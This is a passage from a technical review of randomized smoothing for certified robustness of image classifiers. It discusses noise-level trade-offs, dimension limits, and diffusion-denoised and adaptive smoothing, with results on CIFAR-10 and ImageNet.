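The comparison changes the noise distribution, its location and the certificate at once, so the 24-point gap at 0.05 doesn't measure the effect of moving the noise inside the network. Much of the gap probably comes from the certificate. To certify a radius of 0.05 when two classes share the votes, the top class needs about 76% of them under the Laplace certificate and 58% under the exact Gaussian formula, before allowing for sampling error. Increasing the number of draws from 300 to 1,000 raises the Laplace result to 56.30%, so sampling error accounts for some of the gap too.

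In a closer comparison from the same study, a transformer trained for 400 epochs, with Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$ after the patch embedding, had a certified accuracy of 57.66% at a radius of 0.05. Yan and colleagues certified this model with PixelDP's condition, which again needs about 77% of the votes. Since the layer has a sensitivity of 1, the sensitivity rule allows the exact formula, which would certify more images without retraining.

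The same model certifies 45.27% of images at a radius of 0.1 and none at 0.2, and the zero comes from the sampling. At 0.2, $\epsilon$ is 2, so PixelDP's condition multiplies the upper bound on the runner-up's share by $e^4 \approx 55$. With 300 draws, that bound is at least about 0.0175 even for a class that gets no votes, so no image could pass. With the exact formula, $\alpha = 0.001$ and the same 300 draws, a unanimous vote would certify a radius of about 0.5.

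## How much clean accuracy does a larger radius cost?

The certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ for two classes, so raising $\sigma$ enlarges it only if $p_A$ doesn't fall too far. How fast $p_A$ falls depends on the shape of the region where the base classifier $f$ returns the top class.

### A flat boundary and a small ball

If the boundary of that region is flat and the image lies at distance 1 from it, then $p_A = \Phi(1/\sigma)$, which is 0.977 at $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.841 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.691 at $\sigma = 2$. As with any linear classifier, the radius equals the distance to the boundary at every $\sigma$, and the smoothed classifier $g$ gives the same labels as $f$. The noise level affects the reported radius only because $p_A$ has to be estimated by sampling. With 100,000 draws, CERTIFY would typically report 0.46 at $\sigma = 0.12$ (the maximum possible at that noise level),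 0.91 at 0.25, 0.99 at 0.5 and 0.97 at 2.

Now suppose $f$ returns the class only inside a ball of radius 1 around the image, which for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions. The boundary is as close as before, but it is now that close in every direction. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{3072} \approx 55\sigma$, which varies by only about $0.7\sigma$ between draws. As $\sigma$ increases, nearly all draws therefore leave the ball at about the same noise level.

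| $\sigma$ | Typical noise length | $p_A$ | Radius, if $p_A$ is known exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0170 | 0.94 | 0.999999 | 0.081 |
| 0.0175 | 0.97 | 0.992 | 0.042 |
| 0.0180 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.003 |
| 0.0185 | 1.03 | 0.03 | none |

When $\sigma$ rises by 6%, from 0.0175 to 0.0185, the class's share of the votes falls from nearly all to 3%. For the class to keep half the votes at $\sigma = 0.25$, the ball would need a radius of about 14.

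The formula is also pessimistic in this case. At $\sigma = 0.0170$, the label of $g$ survives any change shorter than about 0.33, four times the certified radius. The certificate depends only on the vote share, which can be the same for a ball and a flat boundary, so it gives the radius for the flat boundary, which is the worse case.

### The 2019 baseline

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level $\sigma$ and used the same $\sigma$ at prediction. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a 110-layer residual network, which they certified on the full test set. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The column for radius 0 is the clean accuracy of the majority vote.

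| CIFAR-10 | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\sigma = 0.12$ | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.50$ | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| $\sigma = 1.00$ | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

On ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 and certified 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of up to about two points.

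| ImageNet | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.50$ | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 1.00$ | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

(A summary table at the start of their paper credits $\sigma = 0.5$ with the 19% at radius 2.0. That must be a slip, because 100,000 draws can't certify more than 1.90 at that noise level.)

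These tables show how $p_A$ falls as $\sigma$ grows. A radius of $2\sigma$ requires about 97.7% of the votes. On ImageNet, 49% of images are correctly labelled with at least that much agreement at $\sigma = 0.25$, 37% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 19% at $\sigma = 1$. On CIFAR-10, the share drops from 42% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 22% at $\sigma = 0.5$.

The networks fall between the two toy cases. If their boundaries were flat, certified accuracy at a fixed radius would be the same for every $\sigma$, apart from the sampling ceiling. At radius 0.5 this nearly holds between $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, where certified accuracy goes from 42% to 43% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 46% on ImageNet. At $\sigma = 1$ it drops to 34% and 38%, so by then $p_A$ is falling faster than it would with a flat boundary. Clean accuracy falls from the start, because the correct class loses its majority first on the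 images with the least margin.

The shape of the noise hardly matters for this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on several families of noise, some with heavier tails than Gaussian noise and some with lighter tails. At the same standard deviation, $p_A$ was almost the same across the families.

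Clean accuracy falls partly because noise can make a correct labelling impossible to learn. Suppose three equally common training images lie on a straight line, each a distance of 1 from the next, with the outer two in class A and the middle one in class B. Once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.85, every possible noisy image is more likely to have come from class A, even one identical to the middle image. The best possible classifier of noisy images then never answers B, however large the network is. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that above a critical noise level, which depends on the training data, a network can no longer fit some labellings that it could fit without noise. How much of the measured loss this explains depends on how close together real images of different classes lie.

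### Choosing sigma when the curves cross

Curves of certified accuracy against radius start higher and fall to zero sooner when $\sigma$ is lower, so curves for different $\sigma$ cross. On CIFAR-10, the best of the four noise levels is $\sigma = 0.12$ at radius 0, 0.25 at radius 0.25, 0.5 from there to about radius 1, and 1.0 beyond that. The choice of $\sigma$ therefore depends on how large a change the classifier should withstand.

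On CIFAR-10, moving from $\sigma = 0.25$ to $\sigma = 0.5$ raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by one point but lowers clean accuracy by 11, so it makes sense only for someone who cares about radii of 0.75 or more. Going to $\sigma = 1$ lowers clean accuracy by another 19 points and raises certified accuracy by 3 points at radius 1.25 and 6 at radius 1.5. On ImageNet a larger $\sigma$ helps more at large radii, since 100,000 draws can't certify radius 2 without it.

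Papers often report the best result at each radius across several noise levels, so a single row combines results from different classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 table, the network that reaches 83% at radius 0 certifies nothing at radius 1.5, and the network that reaches 14% at radius 1.5 classifies only 47% of unaltered images correctly. The newer *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces most of the sampling with an approximation that needs less computation, but it still reports higher clean accuracy at small $\sigma$ and larger radii at large $\sigma$.

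Giving each image its own $\sigma$, with less noise for the difficult ones, lets an attacker change the noise level as well as the image, and in high dimensions a change in noise level is very easy to detect. For an image with 3,072 values, noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ has a length of about 13.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18. At $\sigma = 0.26$ the length is about 14.4, three standard deviations away. A 4% difference in $\sigma$ therefore destroys most of the overlap between noisy copies that the certificate relies on. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that, for this reason, such schemes get worse as the dimension grows. It also proves that, for a given $\sigma$ and $p_A$ at the image, they can never certify a larger radius than the constant-noise formula does.

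*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between images but requires it to be constant throughout the certified region around each one, and proves that the usual certificate is then valid. Its classifiers do well at both small and large radii, which no fixed $\sigma$ achieves, with modest extra computation.

### Certified accuracy without recognition

A constant classifier can do well on certified accuracy, just as it can on the ACR. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are cats, so a classifier that always answers "cat" has 10% clean accuracy and 10% certified accuracy at every radius up to the sampling ceiling (3.81 at $\sigma = 1$). At radius 1.5, it beats the $\sigma = 0.5$ network of Cohen and colleagues, which has 8% certified accuracy, and is not far behind their best network, which has 14%.

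The constant classifier is clearly worse, with 10% clean accuracy against 66%. Certified accuracy at a large radius therefore means little without the same classifier's clean accuracy, especially when there are few classes. On ImageNet, a constant classifier scores 0.1%, so a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3 does require recognising images.

### Which images and classes bear the cost

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* extends the CIFAR-10 measurements to $\sigma = 3$, again with the same noise in training and at prediction. It reports the ACR and the mean radius of the correctly labelled images. Dividing the ACR by that mean gives the share of images that the majority vote labels correctly.

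| $\sigma$ | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images | Share correct | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 35% | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
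| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The mean radius of the correctly classified images rises with the noise level, from 0.34 to 1.80, but this doesn't show that more noise is better, because each increase leaves fewer and easier images in the average. At $\sigma = 3$ the network classifies 18% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The votes on the remaining images are also much closer. The mean radius falls from 2.8 times $\sigma$ at the lowest noise level to 0.6 times $\sigma$ at the highest, which corresponds to a $p_A$ of about 0.73.

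The loss varies widely between classes, which an overall clean accuracy of 47% does not show. The accuracy gap between the best and worst classes is about 26 points at $\sigma = 0.12$ and 52 points at $\sigma = 1$. In the networks that the paper describes individually, accuracy on cats drops from 67% to 22% over that range, while accuracy on ships, the best class, is still 68% at $\sigma = 1$.

*Hidden Cost* explains the loss geometrically. If the region for a class bulges outwards, more than half of the space around an image just inside its edge belongs to other classes. Most noisy copies of the image land there, so $g$ assigns it to a neighbouring class. Smoothing shrinks every such region, so compact classes lose space to the classes that surround them. The ball in the toy case is the extreme example. For two classes, the paper proves that any region that fits inside a cone shrinks at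 the tip.

According to *Hidden Cost*, a region that fits inside a ball of radius $L$ in $d$ dimensions vanishes altogether once $\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt2\,L/\sqrt d$, and no point in it can have a certificate. All valid images, with pixels from 0 to 1, fit inside a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$, so the limit is 0.71 for images of any size. For images with thousands of values the true limit is lower, close to 0.5, by the same calculation as for the small ball. Cohen's networks still work at $\sigma = 1$ because training on noisy images taught them to assign labels far outside the range of valid pixel values.

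If a network was not trained with noise, smoothing quickly makes it nearly constant as $\sigma$ grows. *Hidden Cost* also smoothed such networks, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero, while one class had 98%.

Training with noise pushes the edges of compact classes outwards, which only partly offsets the shrinking. At high $\sigma$, a few classes can expand too far into the others. Training on 10 noisy copies of each image instead of one slightly narrowed the gap in accuracy between classes at $\sigma = 1$, from 22%–73% to 28%–74%. With 50 copies the gap widened, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ one class had 0% accuracy and another 87%. *Hidden Cost* concludes that people should limit the use of large $\sigma$, which seems right when errors on some classes matter more than errors on others.

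### Does the cost grow with the size of the image?

For attacks that limit the largest change to any single value (the l-infinity distance), the certified radius is the l2 radius divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. If an attacker may change every value by up to two steps out of 255, the l2 radius needed on CIFAR-10 is 0.43, and the $\sigma = 0.25$ network of Cohen and colleagues is certifiably correct at that radius on at least 42% of images. On ImageNet the radius needed is 3.04, and at most about 12% of images are certified at that radius, by a network whose clean accuracy is 44%.

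Several researchers have asked whether some cleverer noise would avoid this. Kumar and colleagues prove that noise drawn independently for each pixel value from any one symmetric distribution can't. Their argument uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. If the attacker raises every value by $\epsilon$, the total rises by $d\epsilon$, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$, whatever its shape. A shift of a few times $\sigma/\sqrt d$ per value is then enough to flip the label. For the l-infinity distance the largest radius that anyone can certify from the vote shares is at most

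$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

With $p_A = 0.99$ and two classes, the upper bound on the certified radius is $7.1\,\sigma/\sqrt d$, and Gaussian noise achieves $2.3\,\sigma/\sqrt d$. Other noise of this kind could therefore increase the radius by at most a factor of about three, and the radius would still shrink as $1/\sqrt d$.

Zheng and colleagues ask how much noise a certificate needs. They measure noise by the expected size of its largest value, and they fix how distinguishable the noisy copies of two images may be. The noise must then be at least proportional to $r$ for an l2 radius $r$, and at least proportional to $r\sqrt d$ for an l-infinity radius $r$. Up to a constant, Gaussian noise is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln d}$ of both minimums, where $\sqrt{\ln d}$ is 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet. They also tested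 noise whose density depends on the l-infinity distance, as Gaussian density depends on the l2 distance. Gaussian noise certified about half the CIFAR-10 images at an l-infinity radius of 0.006, and the specialised noise did so at only 0.00015. On ImageNet the radii were 0.0011 and 0.000007.

A bound from 2021 limits the l2 radius under Gaussian noise to roughly $5\sigma$ at any dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states the bound for any symmetric noise, where the radius is less than $5/\sqrt d$ times the radius of the ball that holds a share $p_A$ of the noise. For Gaussian noise that ball has a radius of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the factors of $\sqrt d$ cancel. The l2 radius shrinks with dimension only if the total length of the noise stays fixed while the image grows.

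Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. If $\sigma$ could grow with $\sqrt d$ without changing $p_A$, the l-infinity radius would stay constant. Kumar and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels and training a network for each size at $\sigma = 0.12$. The larger versions had a high enough $p_A$ to outweigh the factor of $\sqrt d$, so the argument holds for the same pictures at different sizes. But when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, the l2 radius hardly grew, and the l-infinity radius fell almost as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. People use high-resolution datasets for harder tasks, such as telling 1,000 classes apart, and the added difficulty offsets the extra tolerance to noise.

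A different reply is to base the certificate on more information. As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, the standard certificate depends only on the vote share, $\sigma$ and the distance, and the proofs of Kumar and colleagues cover only certificates of that kind. The small-ball example showed how loose such a certificate can be. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the vote share under a second distribution, for instance the same noise restricted to its shorter draws. If $f$ is right on nearly all the short draws, the region where it is right can't be a half-space with a boundary close to the image, which rules out the worst case that limits the standard certificate.

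Their theorem assumes that $f$ is correct on every draw of Gaussian noise up to some length, for example the shorter half of the draws. It also needs a modified Gaussian noise whose length varies widely, because ordinary Gaussian noise has nearly the same length on every draw in high dimensions. For large enough $d$, the certified l2 radius is then at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d$, so the l-infinity radius no longer shrinks as images grow. For ImageNet, where $d = 150{,}528$, this lower bound is $7.8\sigma$, twice what the standard formula can certify from 100,000 unanimous votes. For CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$, it would be $1.1\sigma$, which the standard formula already gives at $p_A = 0.87$.

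Using a finite number of draws removes most of this gain. The theorem needs $f$ to be right on all the short draws, and 100,000 unanimous draws show only that it is right on at least 99.993% of them. In simulations that allowed for this, the growth with $d$ soon flattened out. Double sampling still certified larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 draws, and the advantage grew with 200,000 to 800,000. The dimension limit therefore applies to certificates based only on vote shares, and how far other certificates can exceed it depends on how many draws are practical.

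## Which methods reduce the loss of accuracy?

Smoothing lowers accuracy because the base classifier makes more mistakes on noisy images. One remedy is to improve its accuracy on these images, which raises $p_A$ at the same $\sigma$. The other is to use less noise where less is needed. Most of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers, especially ones that remove the noise before classifying the image.

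### Training for noisy images

Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$ for input $x$. Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy copies of each image, minimising the average of

$$-\log F_y(x+z), \qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

SmoothAdv, a method from 2019, also trains on nearby images that an attacker might choose. For each training image, it searches within a set distance for the image $x'$ that maximises

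$$-\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x'+z_i)\right),$$

and then trains the network on noisy copies of $x'$. The average is inside the logarithm, so the search attacks the smoothed prediction and not a single noisy draw. If the correct class keeps a clear lead even at $x'$, its lead at $x$ is usually larger, and so is the certified radius. The search makes every training step more expensive.

MACER, from 2020, avoids the search by putting the radius into the training objective. It minimises

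$$-\log \hat p_y + \lambda\max(\gamma-\hat R,\,0), \qquad \hat R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_y)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{c\neq y}\hat p_c\big)\right).$$

Here $\hat p_c$ is the average probability that the network assigns to class $c$ over a few noisy copies of the image. MACER uses probabilities because a vote count has no useful gradient. The second term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already gets right, and it is zero once the estimated radius reaches $\gamma$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the radius matters compared with accuracy.

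*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collects the published ImageNet results of these methods. Unless stated otherwise, clean accuracy in this section means the accuracy of the majority vote.

| Training method | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Clean | Certified at 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy copies | 67% | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv | 65% | 56% | 40% | 27% |
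| MACER | 68% | 57% | 48% | 25% |

SmoothAdv raises certified accuracy by seven or eight points but lowers clean accuracy by two to four. MACER raises both. On CIFAR-10, its classifier certifies 59% of images at radius 0.5 and has 81% clean accuracy, compared with 42% and 77% for the network that Cohen and colleagues trained at $\sigma = 0.25$.

### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing, from 2020, puts a second network in front of an ordinary classifier to clean up each noisy copy. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as $f$, and the certificate doesn't change. This lets people use an accurate classifier that has never seen noise. But on ImageNet, the early denoisers weren't good enough for the method to beat plain noise training. It certified 33% of images at radius 0.5 with 60% clean accuracy.

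Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. At step $t$ of its training schedule, the model sees $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. To use it for smoothing, one finds the step at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and asks the model for its estimate of the clean image. An ordinary classifier then labels that estimate. Neither network needs any further training.

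At $\sigma = 0.25$, this method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with 82.8% clean accuracy. The best earlier method had certified 57%. The classifier was a large vision transformer with 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images, so smoothing reduced clean accuracy by about six points.

Denoising with a diffusion model loses its advantage at large radii. At radius 3 it certified 13.1% of images, while the best specially trained networks certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original when an image is extremely noisy. Their use of 10,000 draws per image on ImageNet, where earlier work typically used 100,000, probably contributes too. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 draws, an image reaches radius 3 only if at most three draws are classified as something other than the top class. With 100,000 draws, about 100 can be.

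Diffusion models normally generate a picture in hundreds of small steps, but a single step works better for denoising an image before classification. Each ordinary step adds fresh noise, which the model may then replace with details from a different object. A deterministic sampler avoids this by adding no noise. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, it raised the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet (a convolutional network) on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 passes through the diffusion model per noisy copy instead of one.

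Diffusion models beat the denoisers of 2020 even though they are used for only one step, evidently in part because they are trained on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. On images with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the model trained only at that level gave 60.1% accuracy, and the one trained on the full range gave 72.3%.

### The error that the denoiser leaves behind

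Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked at what the classifier receives after denoising. If the noisy image is $x+\sigma\epsilon$ and the diffusion model estimates the noise as $\hat\epsilon$, the denoised image is

$$\hat x = x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon).$$

Any error in the estimate stays in the denoised image, multiplied by $\sigma$. The classifier therefore has to label images that differ from the clean ones it learned from, a problem known as covariate shift. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the original and denoised images grew steadily with $\sigma$.

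Carlini and colleagues had already tried fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune it on the worst ones. For each training image, they draw random noise and move it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising. They then train on the result:

$$\min_\phi\; E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\epsilon}\; -\log F_y\big(\hat x(\epsilon)\big)\right],$$

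where $\phi$ stands for the classifier's weights. The maximum is only approximate, since they take a single gradient step for each image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The diffusion model stays fixed, which keeps the method much cheaper than retraining the denoiser.

On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% without fine-tuning, 68% after fine-tuning on random noise and 74% after fine-tuning on worst-case noise. Clean accuracy, in the same order, was 73%, 76% and 79%. On CIFAR-10 at the same $\sigma$ and radius, certified accuracy was 39.8%, 55.8% and 62.8%, and clean accuracy was 62.0%, 72.8% and 75.2%. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain therefore came from fine-tuning on random noise, and the rest from using worst-case noise instead.

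The ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four or five percentage points. The average certified radii also can't be compared with those of other papers, because they seem to be averaged over only the correctly classified images. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on ImageNet, the reported average is 1.367, but the certified accuracies imply about 1.1 over all test images. Dividing 1.1 by the 79% clean accuracy gives a value close to the reported one.

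### One network for both jobs

Denoising thousands of copies with a diffusion model is slow. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a single network to both denoise and classify. In pretraining, the network learns to give nearly the same internal representation to one image at two neighbouring noise levels, and different representations to different images. This links very noisy versions of an image to the clean one through the noise levels in between. They then fine-tune the network on labelled noisy images, separately for each $\sigma$, and penalise it when two noisy copies of an image get different predictions.

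With 10,000 draws, certifying an ImageNet image took 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the one-step diffusion denoiser. A larger version of the network took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 draws. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it certified 64.0% of images at radius 0.5 and had 77.4% clean accuracy.

Lei and colleagues report that their method beats the diffusion denoiser at every radius, by 5.3 points on average. They compared it with their own run of the denoiser, which used a smaller classifier and certified 61.0% at radius 0.5. The published figure of 71.1% is higher than theirs. Their result is still impressive because they trained the network only on ImageNet.

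### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images keep their label under heavy noise and others lose it under light noise, so the $\sigma$ that gives the largest radius varies by image. The theorem doesn't allow choosing each image's $\sigma$ this way, because an attacker who alters the image may also change its $\sigma$.

Suppose that a base classifier for CIFAR-10 images returns "dog" inside a ball of radius 10 around one particular image $x'$ and "cat" everywhere else. Let $x$ be an image 0.1 away from $x'$, and suppose the rule that sets $\sigma$ for each image gives $\sigma = 0.25$ for $x$ and $\sigma = 0.12$ for $x'$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a length of about 13.9, so practically every noisy copy of $x$ lies outside the ball and gets the label "cat". CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.95 for $x$. But noise with $\sigma = 0.12$ has a length of only about 6.7, so practically all noisy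 copies of $x'$ lie inside the ball and the label there is "dog". The certified radius at $x$ is therefore more than nine times the distance to an image with a different label.

One early method chose the best $\sigma$ for each test image. Lyu and colleagues point out that its analysis isn't sound, except in a version that has to store all the examples.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids this by keeping $\sigma$ constant throughout the certified region, and a second certificate proves that it is constant within a distance $R_\sigma$ of the image. If the usual radius is $R_c$, the final radius is

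$$R=\min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

To get $R_\sigma$, the method treats the choice of noise as a classification problem. A second network classifies noisy copies of the image, and each copy counts as a vote for one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Smoothing this network with a fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0 gives a certified radius for its choice. Both certificates can fail by chance, so each gets half of the allowed failure probability. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 at $\sigma = 1$ with 99% of 100,000 votes.

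The training targets for the network that picks the noise level are rough certified radii, computed with 100 draws for every training image at each noise level. The main classifier can then be fine-tuned on the chosen noise levels. The table gives results on ImageNet with 10,000 draws. Multiscale, an earlier method, uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

| ImageNet | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
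| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed $\sigma = 1.0$ | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing has higher certified accuracy than Multiscale at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% in relative terms (about three to seven percentage points), but lower at radius 2. Its main advantage over fixed noise is that a single classifier matches the clean accuracy of $\sigma = 0.5$ and can still certify some images at radius 2. However, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy at every radius up to 1.5, even though only the dual classifier was fine-tuned.

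The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, the dual classifier certifies 45.3% of images and the fixed $\sigma = 0.5$ classifier certifies 49.5%. At radius 2, the dual classifier certifies 6.7% and the fixed classifier 0%.

This is probably because choosing the noise level is itself hard when the image is noisy. The second network receives the image only with noise of $\sigma = 1$ added, so its vote is often close, which gives a small $R_\sigma$ and limits the final radius.

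Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds instead of 14.07, an increase of 60%. Preparing the training targets takes far more computation on large datasets. For ImageNet, it took 128 graphics cards 42 hours.

### Spreading the noise over several looks

Adaptive smoothing takes several noisy measurements of the image and lets each one depend on the results of the earlier ones. An attacker can influence those results, but the certificate accounts for that influence.

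Each look has the Gaussian differential privacy parameter $\mu_i = r/\sigma_i$, and Lyu and colleagues use the rule that the squares of these parameters add up:

$$\mu^2=\sum_i \mu_i^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

When a model uses two noisy copies of the input, its certified radius follows the usual formula with a combined noise level $\sigma = (1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2)^{-1/2}$. For example, two copies with $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=0.71$ count as one copy with $\sigma = 0.5$. Averaging two independent noisy copies would give the same noise level, so adapting the second copy to the first does not reduce the certified radius.

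Lyu and colleagues process the image in two steps to defend against l-infinity attacks. The first step produces a mask $w$, which gives each value a weight from 0 to 1 according to how much it seems to matter. The second step multiplies the image by the mask before adding noise. If an attacker can change each value by at most $r_\infty$, the masked image changes by an l2 length of at most $\|w\|_2\,r_\infty$, so the noise can shrink in proportion to $\|w\|_2$. If the mask keeps a quarter of the values and drops the rest, the second step needs only half the noise it would need without the mask.

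The gain from masking depends on how much of the picture is irrelevant. To test this, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images onto larger background photographs. On 96 by 96 pixel images with $\sigma = 1$, clean accuracy was 56.3% with the mask and 33.8% with ordinary smoothing. Without a background, the figures were 49.3% and 48.0%. On face photographs, where the task was to tell whether the mouth was open, the mask raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% at $\sigma = 0.5$, for changes of up to 0.004 per pixel value (about one step out of 255).

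On ordinary ImageNet images, certified accuracy for changes of 0.001 rose only from 48.9% to 50.5% at $\sigma = 0.5$, and clean accuracy barely changed. The method took about 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 12. The mask doesn't help against an l2 attacker, who can put the whole change into the pixels the mask keeps.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same accounting to l2 attacks, using a diffusion model that starts from pure noise and builds up the picture in 20 steps. Each step moves the current estimate slightly towards the real image, and the noise in that step hides some of the information taken from that image. The amount of noise can vary from step to step, so a privacy filter adds up the $1/\sigma_i^2$ terms and stops using the image before the total exceeds the limit for the chosen $\sigma$.

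They tested 250 ImageNet images and reported certified accuracy at radius 0.

| | $\sigma = 1.0$ | $\sigma = 1.5$ | $\sigma = 2.0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step denoiser | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Adaptive, with a vote of five classifications per draw | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

The adaptive method does better only at very high noise, where the noisy image gives a single denoising step little information. Clean accuracy, which doesn't require more than half of the votes, differs less, at 55.2% against 57.2% for $\sigma = 1.5$ and 46.8% for both methods at $\sigma = 2$. With 250 images, only the gap at $\sigma = 1.5$ is large compared with the sampling error, and results at radius 0 don't show how the two methods compare at larger radii.

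### The best results so far

The table compares the strongest ImageNet results among these methods. The clean and certified figures in each row come from one classifier at one noise level.

| ImageNet | $\sigma$ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Data beyond ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step diffusion denoiser (2022) | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | Larger dataset, for the classifier |
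| The same | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | The same |
| The same | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | The same |
| Single network for denoising and classifying (2025) | 0.25 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 0% | 0% | None |
| The same | 0.5 | 68.2% | 59.2% | 51.2% | 0% | None |
| The same | 1.0 | 57.2% | 51.0% | 43.4% | 32.6% | None |
| Denoiser with worst-case fine-tuning (2025) | 0.5 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 0% | Not stated |
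| The same | 1.0 | 68% | 60% | 57% | 40% | Not stated |

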